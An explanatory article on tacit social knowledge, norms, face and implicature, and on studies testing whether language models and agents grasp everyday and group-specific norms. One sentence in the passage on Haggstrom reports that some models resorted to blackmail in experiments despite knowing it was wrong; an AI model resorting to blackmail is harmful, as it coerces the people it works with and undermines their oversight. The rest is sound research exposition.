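# Tacit social knowledge and norm understanding in language-model agents

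## What is tacit social knowledge?

Tacit social knowledge is knowing how to behave with other people without being able, or needing, to state the rules. It includes knowing how close to stand to someone, how to turn down an invitation, and which questions don't need an answer. Sociologists, philosophers and linguists have studied it for decades under various names. It now has practical importance for people who build AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it) that has tools and a goal, and takes actions such as sending email without a person approving each step. Agents write to strangers, who reply as they would to anyone who knows how people behave.

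Suppose an agent finds a bug in open-source software and submits a fix through the project's website. A maintainer, one of the volunteers who decide what goes into the software, replies, "Closing. See the contributing guide." The guide explains how outsiders should submit code.

A competent newcomer would infer from those five words that the maintainer has rejected the submission as it stands, and that the newcomer should find the reason in the guide without further help. They would also understand that a corrected version may be welcome, unless the guide rules that out, and that resending the same code or arguing about the decision would annoy people. They wouldn't infer much about the maintainer's mood from the short reply, since people who answer strangers in their spare time often write briefly. Almost none of this is in the reply, and much of it is probably not in the guide either.

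### Knowledge that goes unsaid

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". He started from the claim, quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot explain how. His claim leaves open whether people could put such knowledge into words a piece at a time, or whether some of it can never be put into words.

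The sociologist Harry Collins deals with this by dividing tacit knowledge into kinds. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new design of laser. No scientist built a working copy from written sources alone, and all who succeeded had talked to someone who already had one. Collins later wrote in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the scientists passed on in person was tacit "for no deep reason". Some people kept secrets, and others did not realise what their visitors needed to hear. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down if they took the trouble. Bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle are a separate kind, which Collins thinks science can also make explicit in principle.

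The remaining kind is collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in the life of a group. As far as Collins can foresee, nobody will manage to spell it out. In Collins's example, a martial artist could win a bout by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but this would not be a right move, and only the community of martial artists decides what counts as right.

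A contributing guide is a project's attempt to write down its relational knowledge, such as the rule that contributors run the tests first or make one change at a time. It is much harder to write down when a rule allows exceptions, which corrections are too trivial to be worth everyone's time, or how long to wait before asking again. An outsider can't easily tell whether something is missing from the guide because nobody wrote it down or because it is hard to write down. As Collins observes about the lasers, the learner has to deal with someone who knows, whatever the reason the knowledge was left out.

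*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises an objection to the laser case that applies to all imitators. The laser needed a short top lead, and some of the scientists used one only because the design they copied had it. Nobody knew that the length mattered. The paper doubts that this was knowledge at all, since the builders were not responding to the length of the lead and would have had no warning if a changed design had required a different length. Good manners can also come from copying, so correct behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence of an ability to cope with unfamiliar ones.

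### Exposing the background

A researcher can find out that people know something they cannot state by acting as though they did not know it. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1967) did this with the help of students in *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. In a preliminary exercise, the students wrote down an ordinary conversation on the left of a sheet and what the speakers had understood by it on the right. One husband had told his wife that their son "succeeded in putting a penny in a parking meter today without being picked up". In the right-hand column, the student had to add that the boy was four, that they were on the way home from nursery school, and that until then someone had always lifted him to reach the slot. The wife understood without being told any of this, and asked at once whether her husband had taken the boy to the record store, because she had worked out that a parking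 meter meant they had stopped somewhere.

Garfinkel then told students to start an ordinary conversation with a friend or acquaintance and to insist that the other person clarify commonplace remarks, without showing that the request was unusual. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five such encounters. When one woman mentioned that she had had a flat tire, the student asked, "What do you mean, you had a flat tire?" She looked stunned, then replied with hostility, "What a crazy question!" When a man asked "How are you?", the student asked whether he meant health, finances, school work or peace of mind. The man went red and said he had only been trying to be polite. Another subject asked, "What came over you? We never talk this way, do we?"

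These are the students' own accounts, and Garfinkel printed the ones he considered typical without counting how many of the twenty-five ended in anger. They show that merely asking what someone meant can easily provoke anger, but not how often it does. Garfinkel concluded that people expect one another to let vague remarks stand and wait for later ones to make them clear. He called these expectations "seen but unnoticed" features of talk, and people try to restore them as soon as somebody departs from them. A participant who lacks the background therefore can't safely make up for it by asking for thorough clarification. An agent that asked a volunteer maintainer to specify the sense of "closing" would be doing what Garfinkel's students did, and could provoke the same reaction.

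### Norms and sanctions

Garfinkel's subjects were enforcing social norms. A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, maintained by disapproval of those who breach it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more exact definition in *The Grammar of Society*. For a social norm to exist, enough people must know of a rule, recognise the situations it applies to, and prefer to follow it provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that those others expect them to do the same. Without these beliefs, they no longer prefer to follow the rule. Someone who habitually tells the truth might stop after finding that everyone else lies, and might not have known beforehand that their honesty depended on other people's.

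The two conditions distinguish norms from habits, moral rules and conventions. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is only a habit, since nobody does it because others do. A moral rule binds regardless of what others do. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), Bicchieri points out that "nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "my fellow soldiers did it" does not excuse an atrocity. A convention, such as shaking hands rather than bowing, does depend on what others do, but following it suits everyone, whereas norms typically require people to give something up.

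Bicchieri uses game theory to show what a norm changes. For example, two contributors might rely on the same few volunteers to review their code. Each can cooperate by spending an extra hour following the guide, or defect by skipping it and leaving the work to the volunteers. The table ranks the four outcomes for one contributor, first in the standard prisoner's dilemma and then with a norm of cooperation.

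| This contributor | The other | Rank without a norm | Rank with a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Second | Best |
| Cooperates | Defects | Worst | Worst |
| Defects | Cooperates | Best | Third |
| Defects | Defects | Third | Second |

Without a norm, defecting is better whatever the other contributor does, so both defect and get their third choice. With a norm, defecting against a cooperator drops from best to third, which Bicchieri attributes to sanctions. Two outcomes are now stable, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does. The outcome a group gets depends on what its members expect of each other. This helps to explain why a maintainer might reject a useful correction over a skipped step, because everyone who saw it accepted would conclude that the guide is optional.

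A sanction is any response that marks a breach of a norm. Bicchieri's examples range from gossip and ridicule to open censure and ostracism, and silence can also be a sanction. The message "Closing" is a mild sanction if the submission ignored the guide. A newcomer might overestimate its severity and take it as a personal insult, or read it as a routine status message and miss that they did something wrong.

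Norms are hard to learn by observation, especially those that forbid things. When everybody obeys a rule against staring at passers-by, an observer sees nothing that reveals the rule. Bicchieri remarks that people learn such rules only by trial and error. People also can't identify a norm simply by consulting their own opinions. In the early 1970s, a researcher asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

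Many norms are also local. They hold in one group, such as a team or a group chat, while another group may have the opposite norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give the example of an online moderator, who would be wrong to run a comedy forum like a corporate support forum. The moderator relies partly on written rules and partly on remembering how the community dealt with earlier disruptions. Norms also differ between software projects. Some maintainers want to discuss a change before anyone submits code, and others would rather see the code first.

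### Face and implicature

Norms specify what people should do, but they do not explain why a rejection stings or how five words convey so much. In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1967) uses the term "face" for what is at stake when a rejection stings. In any encounter, a person takes what Goffman calls a line, a way of acting that expresses a view of the situation and the people in it. Face is the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through that line, meaning the public standing a person claims, which others can respect or threaten. People protect each other's face as well as their own. Goffman mentions street sellers who know that a reluctant customer may buy something just to spare the seller an embarrassing scene.

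Someone who submits code presents themselves as a useful contributor, and a public rejection threatens that image. The pointer to the guide makes the rejection slightly worse because it suggests that the contributor didn't read the guide. The maintainer also has face to lose, as a fair judge of other people's work, and a contributor who replies that the decision was unreasonable attacks it in front of the whole project.

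In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how speakers convey more than their literal words. What they convey this way is called an implicature, and listeners work it out from context. In Grice's best-known example, a driver says that the car is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the driver concludes that it is, because the driver assumes that the passer-by is trying to help and a closed garage would be no help. Grice held that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, and he broke this down into maxims: give as much information as the listener needs, be truthful, be relevant and be clear.

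The same reasoning applies to the maintainer's reply. A guide has no obvious connection with closing a submission, so if the maintainer is being relevant, the guide must contain the reason. If the maintainer has given as much information as the contributor needs, the guide should be enough without a longer explanation. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) describes a weakness of this method, which is that a listener with different background assumptions will reason just as carefully and arrive at something the speaker never meant. For example, a contributor who assumes that polite people always explain themselves will conclude that this maintainer is being rude.

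### From text to agent

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Predicting how an apology continues requires some grasp of how apologies usually go, so the training favours models that capture such regularities. Post-training then gives the model an assistant's manner, which it uses by default unless something in the context changes it. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, in which people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own attempts, and the developers then tuned the model towards answers that would rank highly. Developers have since added other sources of feedback, such as ratings from other models and automatic checks that code runs. To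 make an agent, developers connect the model to software that carries out its instructions, such as editing a file or sending a message. The software adds each result to the model's context, and the model writes the next instruction. The model's internal numbers normally stay fixed during this work, so the agent has to learn about a particular project from the text in its context or from notes it has saved.

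Scholars disagree about whether training on text can supply the collective kind of tacit knowledge, and Collins argues that reading the internet is no substitute for growing up in a society. "Tacit social knowledge" also covers several abilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

A model may be able to predict what people find appropriate. Researchers test this by describing a situation, asking the model to judge it, and comparing its answers with those of human raters. In the example, researchers would ask the model whether a contributor should argue with the maintainer.

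An agent can make such a judgement and still not act on it, so testing its behaviour means watching what it does when the norm conflicts with finishing its task. Bicchieri reports that people's personal beliefs about right conduct, even about honesty, tend not to correlate with their behaviour, and that their beliefs about what their group expects predict it better. An agent might therefore answer every question about etiquette correctly and still resubmit the code within a minute.

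An agent needs to pick up local norms when general knowledge gives the wrong answer or none. Here the agent has to infer from earlier exchanges that this project routinely closes unannounced submissions and that its regulars take no offence. Testing this ability requires a group whose rules differ from the usual ones and do not appear in the instructions.

Finally, tacit social knowledge includes noticing and mending a breach after committing one. People get constant practice at this. Abbaschian cites a finding that someone in a conversation stops to sort out a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Researchers call this repair, and all its forms depend on somebody detecting the problem. The agent in the example has only five words to detect it from. It has to recognise that it may have skipped a step that matters to these people, find out which one, and correct the mistake without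 taking up more of the maintainer's evening.

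## Can models learn from text what people find appropriate?

Almost everything a language model learns about manners comes from human writing. Sceptics consider text a poor source of social norms because writers seldom explain them to readers who already know them, but people also write a great deal about behaviour that annoyed or embarrassed them. Since 2025, researchers have compared models' judgements with large surveys to find out how much models can learn from text.

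### What goes unwritten

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people mention it. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples from Gordon and Van Durme (2013). Grass is usually green, but writers rarely mention it because readers assume it. Motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, yet plane crashes appear far more often in the news. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), reporting bias makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Impossible events cause less trouble because they hardly ever appear in text, so models correctly treat them as improbable.

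People rarely write about ordinary good manners, because they take them for granted. Few would record that they got into a lift, faced the door and said nothing. If writers mention lifts mainly when something odd happened in one, a model that relied only on how often behaviours appear in text would overestimate how often people behave oddly in lifts.

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, make a different objection in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, which they wrote when Microsoft and Google were first adding chatbots to their search engines. They observe that much of daily life follows loose scripts, such as the one for ordering in a restaurant, and that these scripts don't depend mainly on words, since tourists manage by pointing. Social norms keep people following the scripts. People not only conform to these norms but are bound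 by them, because others penalize violations.

Browning and LeCun attribute much of people's grasp of norms to emotion. Children learn to feel anger at indecency, disgust at an offensive remark and shame when caught lying. These feelings let adults react at once to something inappropriate, and foresee whether a remark will come across as a brilliant joke or end a career. A single breach also casts doubt on a person's whole character, so even selfish people behave well to protect their reputation. Browning and LeCun argue that a chatbot, which has no shame and no reputation to defend, conforms loosely to norms only because conforming text is probable, and that a different prompt can make a racist tirade probable instead.

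Their argument combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about motivation, and one can be true without the other. Haggstrom (2025) insists on this distinction in *LLM knowledge of social norms*. People often break norms they know, and models that resorted to blackmail in experiments almost certainly had the information that blackmail is wrong. Haggstrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with the examinations of imperial China, which promoted officials who wrote convincing essays on Confucian ethics. Those officials could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, but they did not necessarily live by Confucian ethics. A survey of models' judgements works like such an examination, so it can test only the claim about knowledge.

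The dispute over knowledge is part of a longer one about embodied cognition, the theory that understanding grows out of bodily experience of the world. In an earlier essay reported by The Decoder, Browning and LeCun argued that much of human knowledge is not linguistic, citing IKEA manuals that consist entirely of pictures. Tenenbaum (2026), who builds computational models of human thought, likewise holds that language alone is not enough to build thinking machines. A strong version of the embodied theory holds that nobody can understand social situations without having been in them, while a moderate version allows people to learn about them from other people's descriptions. The difference matters for language models because the people who wrote their training text had bodies and had themselves been embarrassed and scolded.

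### What gets written down

People also write about the sanctions that Browning and LeCun emphasise. They tell anecdotes about guests who stay too long and complain on forums about colleagues who reply to the whole company. Bicchieri observed that people learn prohibitions only by trial and error. A large collection of text describes the mistakes of millions of people, far more than one person could make. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which Bicchieri co-wrote, describes gossip as an easy way to spread news of what people do and what others disapprove of, without anyone having to confront the offender. A model can also learn from gossip that people post online. Fiction is another source, since a novelist who wants to embarrass a character has to describe the situation and how others respond.

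Advice is perhaps the richest source, because people ask for it when the obvious rule isn't enough. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel of guests, usually three, advises listeners. One listener's partner still went for walks with an ex-girlfriend and mentioned it only when asked. The listener didn't want to forbid the meetings but felt that he was hiding them. The researchers extracted an average of about eight possible courses of action per dilemma, including one or two that the panel advised against. Discussions like this bring out conditions that a simple rule omits. The paper illustrates such conditions with the Danish norm that people avoid small talk on public transport unless the train is late.

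Kostiuk and colleagues chose the programme partly because it exists mainly as audio, so models were less likely to have trained on it. They compared the panels' advice with that of six models. A small Mistral model agreed with the panels more than GPT-5 did, so a larger model isn't always better at this. They acknowledge that the dilemmas have a reporting bias, because the programme's editors may prefer entertaining problems to common ones.

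A model may also be able to fill gaps by generalising. If it has learned separately how people behave at job interviews and what singing is like for bystanders, it doesn't need a sentence about singing at interviews. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found some support for this in a simpler case, when they asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier work had shown that small models exaggerate the bias in their training text, but their results suggested that very large models could overcome some forms of it.

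Some researchers took a more direct approach and wrote norms down. Social Chemistry 101 (2020) contains 292,000 labelled statements about everyday situations, and NormBank (2023) ties norms to particular settings. Both mostly sort behaviour into categories such as acceptable and unacceptable, whereas later studies use degrees of acceptability.

### A test on American norms

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested four models against a survey of everyday behaviour in the United States. Following a method from 1974, the survey's designers paired each of 37 behaviours, such as flirting, belching and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. Few people can have written about some of the resulting 555 scenarios, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift, so a model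 that could only repeat common remarks would struggle with them.

The survey also had 555 respondents, all from the United States. Each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May 2025, Strimling and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that such respondents would give, to two decimal places and without explanation. They asked five times about each scenario and averaged the answers.

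In a linear fit, GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings (R² = 0.89). The mean absolute difference between its estimates and the average ratings was 0.68 points, smaller than for any of the 555 respondents. Because respondents could give only whole numbers, the researchers repeated the comparison with rounded estimates, which were still closer to the averages than the ratings of 553 respondents.

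OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 that summer, and in August the researchers repeated the test with three newer models.

| Model | Average error, in points | Respondents beaten | Respondents beaten when rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest R², at 0.91, but a larger average error than GPT-4.5. R² ignores any uniform shift, so a model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would have an R² of 1 and an average error of one point. GPT-5 therefore captured the relative standing of the scenarios slightly better than GPT-4.5 but placed them less accurately on the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest R², at 0.82, and repeatedly gave the same few values, such as 2.35 and 7.85.

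These results suggest that text contains enough about ordinary manners for models to learn them. Even the weakest of the four models captured most of the differences between hundreds of mechanically generated scenarios.

### Errors that models share

GPT-4.5's worst error was its rating for waving to a friend in one's own room. It gave this 3.02, on the inappropriate side of the scale, while the respondents' average was 7.72. The other three models were all within about a point of the average. GPT-4.5 also rated reading in church at 2.73, while people gave it 6.43. Claude Sonnet 4's rating was even lower, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was also too low, and GPT-5's was too high.

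Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models rated "reading" as if it meant reading for oneself during a service, whereas respondents probably thought of hymns and scripture. They offer similar explanations for two errors that all four models made about behavior at the cinema. The models overrated kissing by between 1.5 and 3 points, perhaps because books and films are full of such kisses but rarely describe the people sitting behind the couple. The models also underrated mumbling, perhaps because "mumble" is usually a criticism, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The researchers admit that these explanations are guesses, though reporting bias would produce an error like the one about kissing.

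The researchers also checked whether the models tended to err in the same direction as one another across all 555 scenarios. The correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

Shared errors matter because they weaken an obvious safeguard, which is to ask several models and average their answers. If *n* models have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of models has an error correlation of *r*, then the typical error of their average, as a fraction of one model's error, is

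√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Averaging four models would halve the error if their errors were unrelated. Strimling and colleagues report six pairwise correlations between these errors, which average about 0.49. With that much correlation, the average of four models would still have 79% of the error of a single model, and adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not bring it below 70%.

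In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) studied biased responses to headlines. Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.611, but language models' accuracy only from 0.61 to 0.652. Few of the models showed a gender bias individually, but their combined answers showed a significant one.

People tend to misjudge social situations in different ways, so one person can often learn from another's mistake. If thousands of agents run on a few similar models, they may all make the same mistake, and a second model that checks the first may approve it.

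### Comparing a model with a person

The claim that a model beat every respondent needs careful interpretation, because the model estimated an average rating while each person gave their own. The following made-up example has three people and three scenarios.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing in a park | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Eating on a bus | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
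| Cursing in a bar | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean distance from average | 2 | 2 | 2 | | 1 |

The model beats all three people, although it never gets an average right. The people lose because they answered a question about their own view. Each of them might know exactly what the group thinks. Ann, for example, may love singing in parks and know that other people are less keen. If somebody had asked Ann, Ben and Cal to estimate the averages, all three could have answered 6, 5 and 4 and beaten the model. A model that answered 5 every time would also beat the original model in this example, with a mean distance of 0.67, without using any information about parks, buses or bars.

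A constant answer, however, would explain none of the variance between scenarios. The 89% is therefore much better evidence that GPT-4.5 had learned something about norms than its rank among the respondents is. Averaging five answers may also have helped the models a little by reducing random variation, whereas each person rated a scenario only once.

Strimling and colleagues anticipated the objection, and reply that people judging appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, and only to a lesser extent their personal taste. On this view, someone who rates singing on a bus is already estimating what their society thinks of it, much as a model does. They cite psychological research which found that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgements.

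The reply has some merit, because respondents judged how appropriate a behaviour was, not whether they liked it. But people can tell their own view from the general one, as the Oregon landlords did when they guessed that others were less tolerant than themselves. Respondents to the American survey gave only one rating per scenario, so their answers can't show how much of their distance from the average came from misjudging other people and how much from disagreeing with them. Strimling and colleagues accept that a fairer comparison would give people and models the same task.

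Haggstrom draws the opposite conclusion about fairness and calls the game "rigged in favor of humans", because human opinion defines the right answer. But the right answer is the average opinion, and nobody had asked the respondents to try to match it.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested 2,046 people and 35 models on 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". People and models were both asked whether they agreed with a statement and whether most other people would. Their scores combined how often they agreed with the majority and how well they predicted the majority's opinion. On this measure, 25 of the 35 models fell below the median person, and the best model scored higher than only 64.5% of the human participants.

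These were statements of common sense, though, and many had nothing to do with manners. Many of the models were also small or old, and the score penalised a model for disagreeing with the majority even when it correctly predicted the majority's answer. The study therefore doesn't refute the result on American norms, but it shows how much a model's rank among people can depend on the questions and the scoring.

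### Judging without experience

Strimling and colleagues conclude that their results challenge strong versions of the embodied theory. If understanding what is appropriate required having been on a bus or in a church, the models should have done much worse. The results are still consistent with the moderate version, since the models learned from text written by people who had been in those places.

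However, the models did not learn from text alone. Browning and LeCun themselves note that post-training pushes a chatbot towards what a human would judge appropriate. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on images, sound and video. The experiment can't separate what the models learned by predicting text from what these other sources added.

It also tests only the part of social skill that researchers can put into words. Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that researchers have to express an ability in language to test a text-only model on it. A model that reads "laughing at a job interview" is given the features that matter, whereas a person in the room has to notice them among everything else that is going on, including the interviewer's expression. An agent that works through email and chat has less to notice, but nobody describes the situation for it either.

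Browning and LeCun's point about emotions leads to a more demanding test. If people need emotions to foresee how others will react, then a system without them should be worse at predicting reactions than at judging the act itself. Rai and colleagues took 450 norm violations from Social Chemistry 101 and asked 871 people what the offender and observers would feel, and what the observers would do. The observers were close friends or relatives, acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers. The researchers put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

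People's answers depended heavily on the observer's relationship to the offender. They expected someone close to the offender to confront them directly 35% of the time, but a stranger only 8% of the time. They expected close observers to do nothing 22% of the time and strangers 60%. The models predicted sanctions more often than people did. The openly available models overstated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66%. Most of the larger commercial models' errors were less extreme, and these models more often predicted that strangers would do nothing. When asked what observers ought to do, the models shifted from gossip towards open confrontation, while people continued to prefer restraint.

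The models also underestimated how often people expect those close to an offender to feel shame or guilt themselves. Together, these made up about 19% of the emotions that people attributed to close observers, but between 4% and 11% in the models' answers.

As few as three people rated each scenario, so the survey is only a rough guide to any single case, but the overall pattern is clear. Reporting bias is a plausible explanation, since people write about confronting someone who jumped a queue more often than about seeing it and saying nothing. If this is right, models learn from text which acts are wrong better than they learn how often people ignore them.

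### Norms in ninety societies

The American test could not show whether models know how norms differ from place to place. In September 2026, three of the same researchers, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, published a much larger comparison, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. It used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated everyday scenarios. The 150 scenarios paired 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

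Within the typical society, a model's estimates correlated well with the survey averages across the 150 scenarios, at between 0.83 and 0.87. But a model can achieve this without knowing much about any particular country, because societies broadly agree. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* describes a remarkable consistency across cultures, with subtle variations. A model that gave nearly the same ratings for every country would do well within each one but fail to show how they differ.

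The models underestimated how much societies differ. Eriksson and colleagues measured how widely the average rating for each scenario varied across societies, and the spread in the models' estimates was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. Correcting for random noise from the survey's small samples raised these figures only to between 47% and 54%. Within a society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so avoidance of the ends of the scale doesn't explain the gap.

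The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, the correlation across societies between their estimates and the survey was 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5 averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity, but call this provisional because they compared only 15 behaviours. This fits the idea that models learn best about norms that people argue over.

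The models also did less well against individual respondents than in the American test. Depending on the model, they came closer to the survey averages than 46% to 82% of respondents in an average society. In single societies, the figure ranged from 2% to 99%. The objection about different tasks applies here too, so even these numbers may overstate the models' performance.

The models' estimates were more accurate for more developed societies. This apparent bias towards rich countries mostly, and sometimes entirely, disappeared once the researchers controlled for how unusual a society's norms were and how sharply its people distinguished between scenarios. They also asked the models how norms had changed in 26 societies over twenty years. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios. The other three models got between 46% and 52% right, less than the 56% they would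 have achieved by always guessing that norms had loosened.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents in the average society were students. But the mismatch between the samples and the general population can't explain much of the failure, because when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with the students' ratings, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

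Models may know more about other societies than they show when asked in English. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with 30 scenarios in 16 societies, asking in the language of each society's survey. This helped a little. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimates differed more between societies, making up 22% to 69% of the variation that had been missing.

Part of that extra spread did not reflect knowledge, however. The researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Asking about each country in its own language, rather than in English, brought the differences between countries closer to the real ones in two of the models but not in the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided another check, because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model recovered the difference between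 the two countries' norms in either English or Arabic.

Finally, the researchers left out the name of the society, as most people do when they ask a chatbot about manners. Three of the models gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to those it had given for Australia, with the United States second. These ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. Depending on the model, they matched the actual norms of between 3 and 23 other societies better.

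## Can an agent pick up the unstated rules of a particular group?

Models reproduce the differences between countries poorly, even though people have written a great deal about most countries. A team of six or a private group chat leaves almost no text for a model to train on. An agent that joins such a group has to learn the group's rules by watching what members do and how they respond to one another's mistakes.

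### Why general knowledge runs out

In the theory of appropriateness by Leibo and colleagues, appropriate behaviour depends on context, is often arbitrary and sometimes changes quickly. They illustrate the role of context with a story from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, rings a college friend there and ends up staying with her. She skips over her friend's journals when looking for something to read in bed, but helps herself to breakfast the next morning without asking. In Tokyo, Martha would have hesitated to ring an old friend, because she wouldn't know whether an unexpected call was polite or whether the friend would feel obliged to entertain her. She has the same general knowledge of manners in both cities, but in Tokyo it isn't enough for her to work out what to do.

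People can take a norm seriously even if it is arbitrary, meaning that the group could just as well have settled on another. Leibo and colleagues mention a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. Norms can also change quickly. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority had grown to about a quarter of the members. A model can't have learned in training a rule that a software project adopted after the training ended.

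Leibo and colleagues also distinguish how people deal with strangers from how they deal with friends and family. No individual can change the norms that apply between strangers, but friends develop their own arrangements, such as taking turns to pay for dinner. An agent that works with the same team for months would have to learn both the general norms and the team's own arrangements.

According to the theory, people do all this mostly without deliberating. In effect, they ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in that situation. The brain fills in the answer from past cases, much as a language model continues a text. If this is right, a language model should pick up a group's habits easily.

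A norm differs from a habit in that people disapprove when someone breaks it. Everyone on a team may sign messages with their initials but not mind when a newcomer doesn't. A newcomer who only copies what the team does can't tell which practices the team would enforce.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, calls the missing ability normative competence. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competent agent as one that detects sanctions, works out which behaviour prompted them, and adjusts its own conduct. Small children can do some of this. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which two- and three-year-olds inferred a norm after a single observation and objected when others broke it.

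Hadfield and her collaborators test models with "silly rules", which a group enforces even though they serve no practical purpose. If the researchers invent a rule, it can't be in any model's training data, so a model that follows it must have learned it from the group.

### A newcomer that gets no answer

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) set up a community of two models that withhold their answers from anyone who breaks the community's rule. Both members are copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, an even smaller open model from Google. All three work on difficult multiple-choice questions, and the newcomer answers more of them correctly when it can read the members' reasoning.

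For each question, the newcomer first writes an answer. If its message follows the hidden norm, the members send back their own answers and reasoning. Otherwise, they send only "No response." The newcomer then revises its message and tries again, for three rounds. At first it mostly watches the members talk to each other, but it takes part more often over the course of 50 questions. Its instructions encourage it to restart the discussion if others won't engage, but they don't mention that the community has a rule.

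Most of the 48 norms are simple requirements on wording or format, such as including a tick symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs or ending with a farewell. Ten involve made-up words, so the newcomer may have to begin with "gramblix" or write "plok" instead of "therefore".

The simplest version of the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. A version that used Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model from Anthropic, also mostly failed to follow the norms.

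Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate step in which another model rewrites the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct edit gives the model several past conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them. The model never has to state a rule.
- Infer and edit has the model first sum up the rule in a sentence or two, and then change the draft to satisfy it.
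- The contrastive module also supplies the newcomer's failed messages, so that the model can look for something that the members' messages have and the failed ones lack.
- The theory-of-mind module takes its name from the psychological term for working out what others think. The model writes down its own best guess and its doubts, then what each member seems to believe the rule is, and combines them into a new guess.

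All four helped, but unevenly. Direct edit did best on average, with messages that followed the norm about 61% of the time. Infer and edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three models compared inside the modules, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If the model sums up the rule wrongly in infer and edit, every later edit is wrong too.

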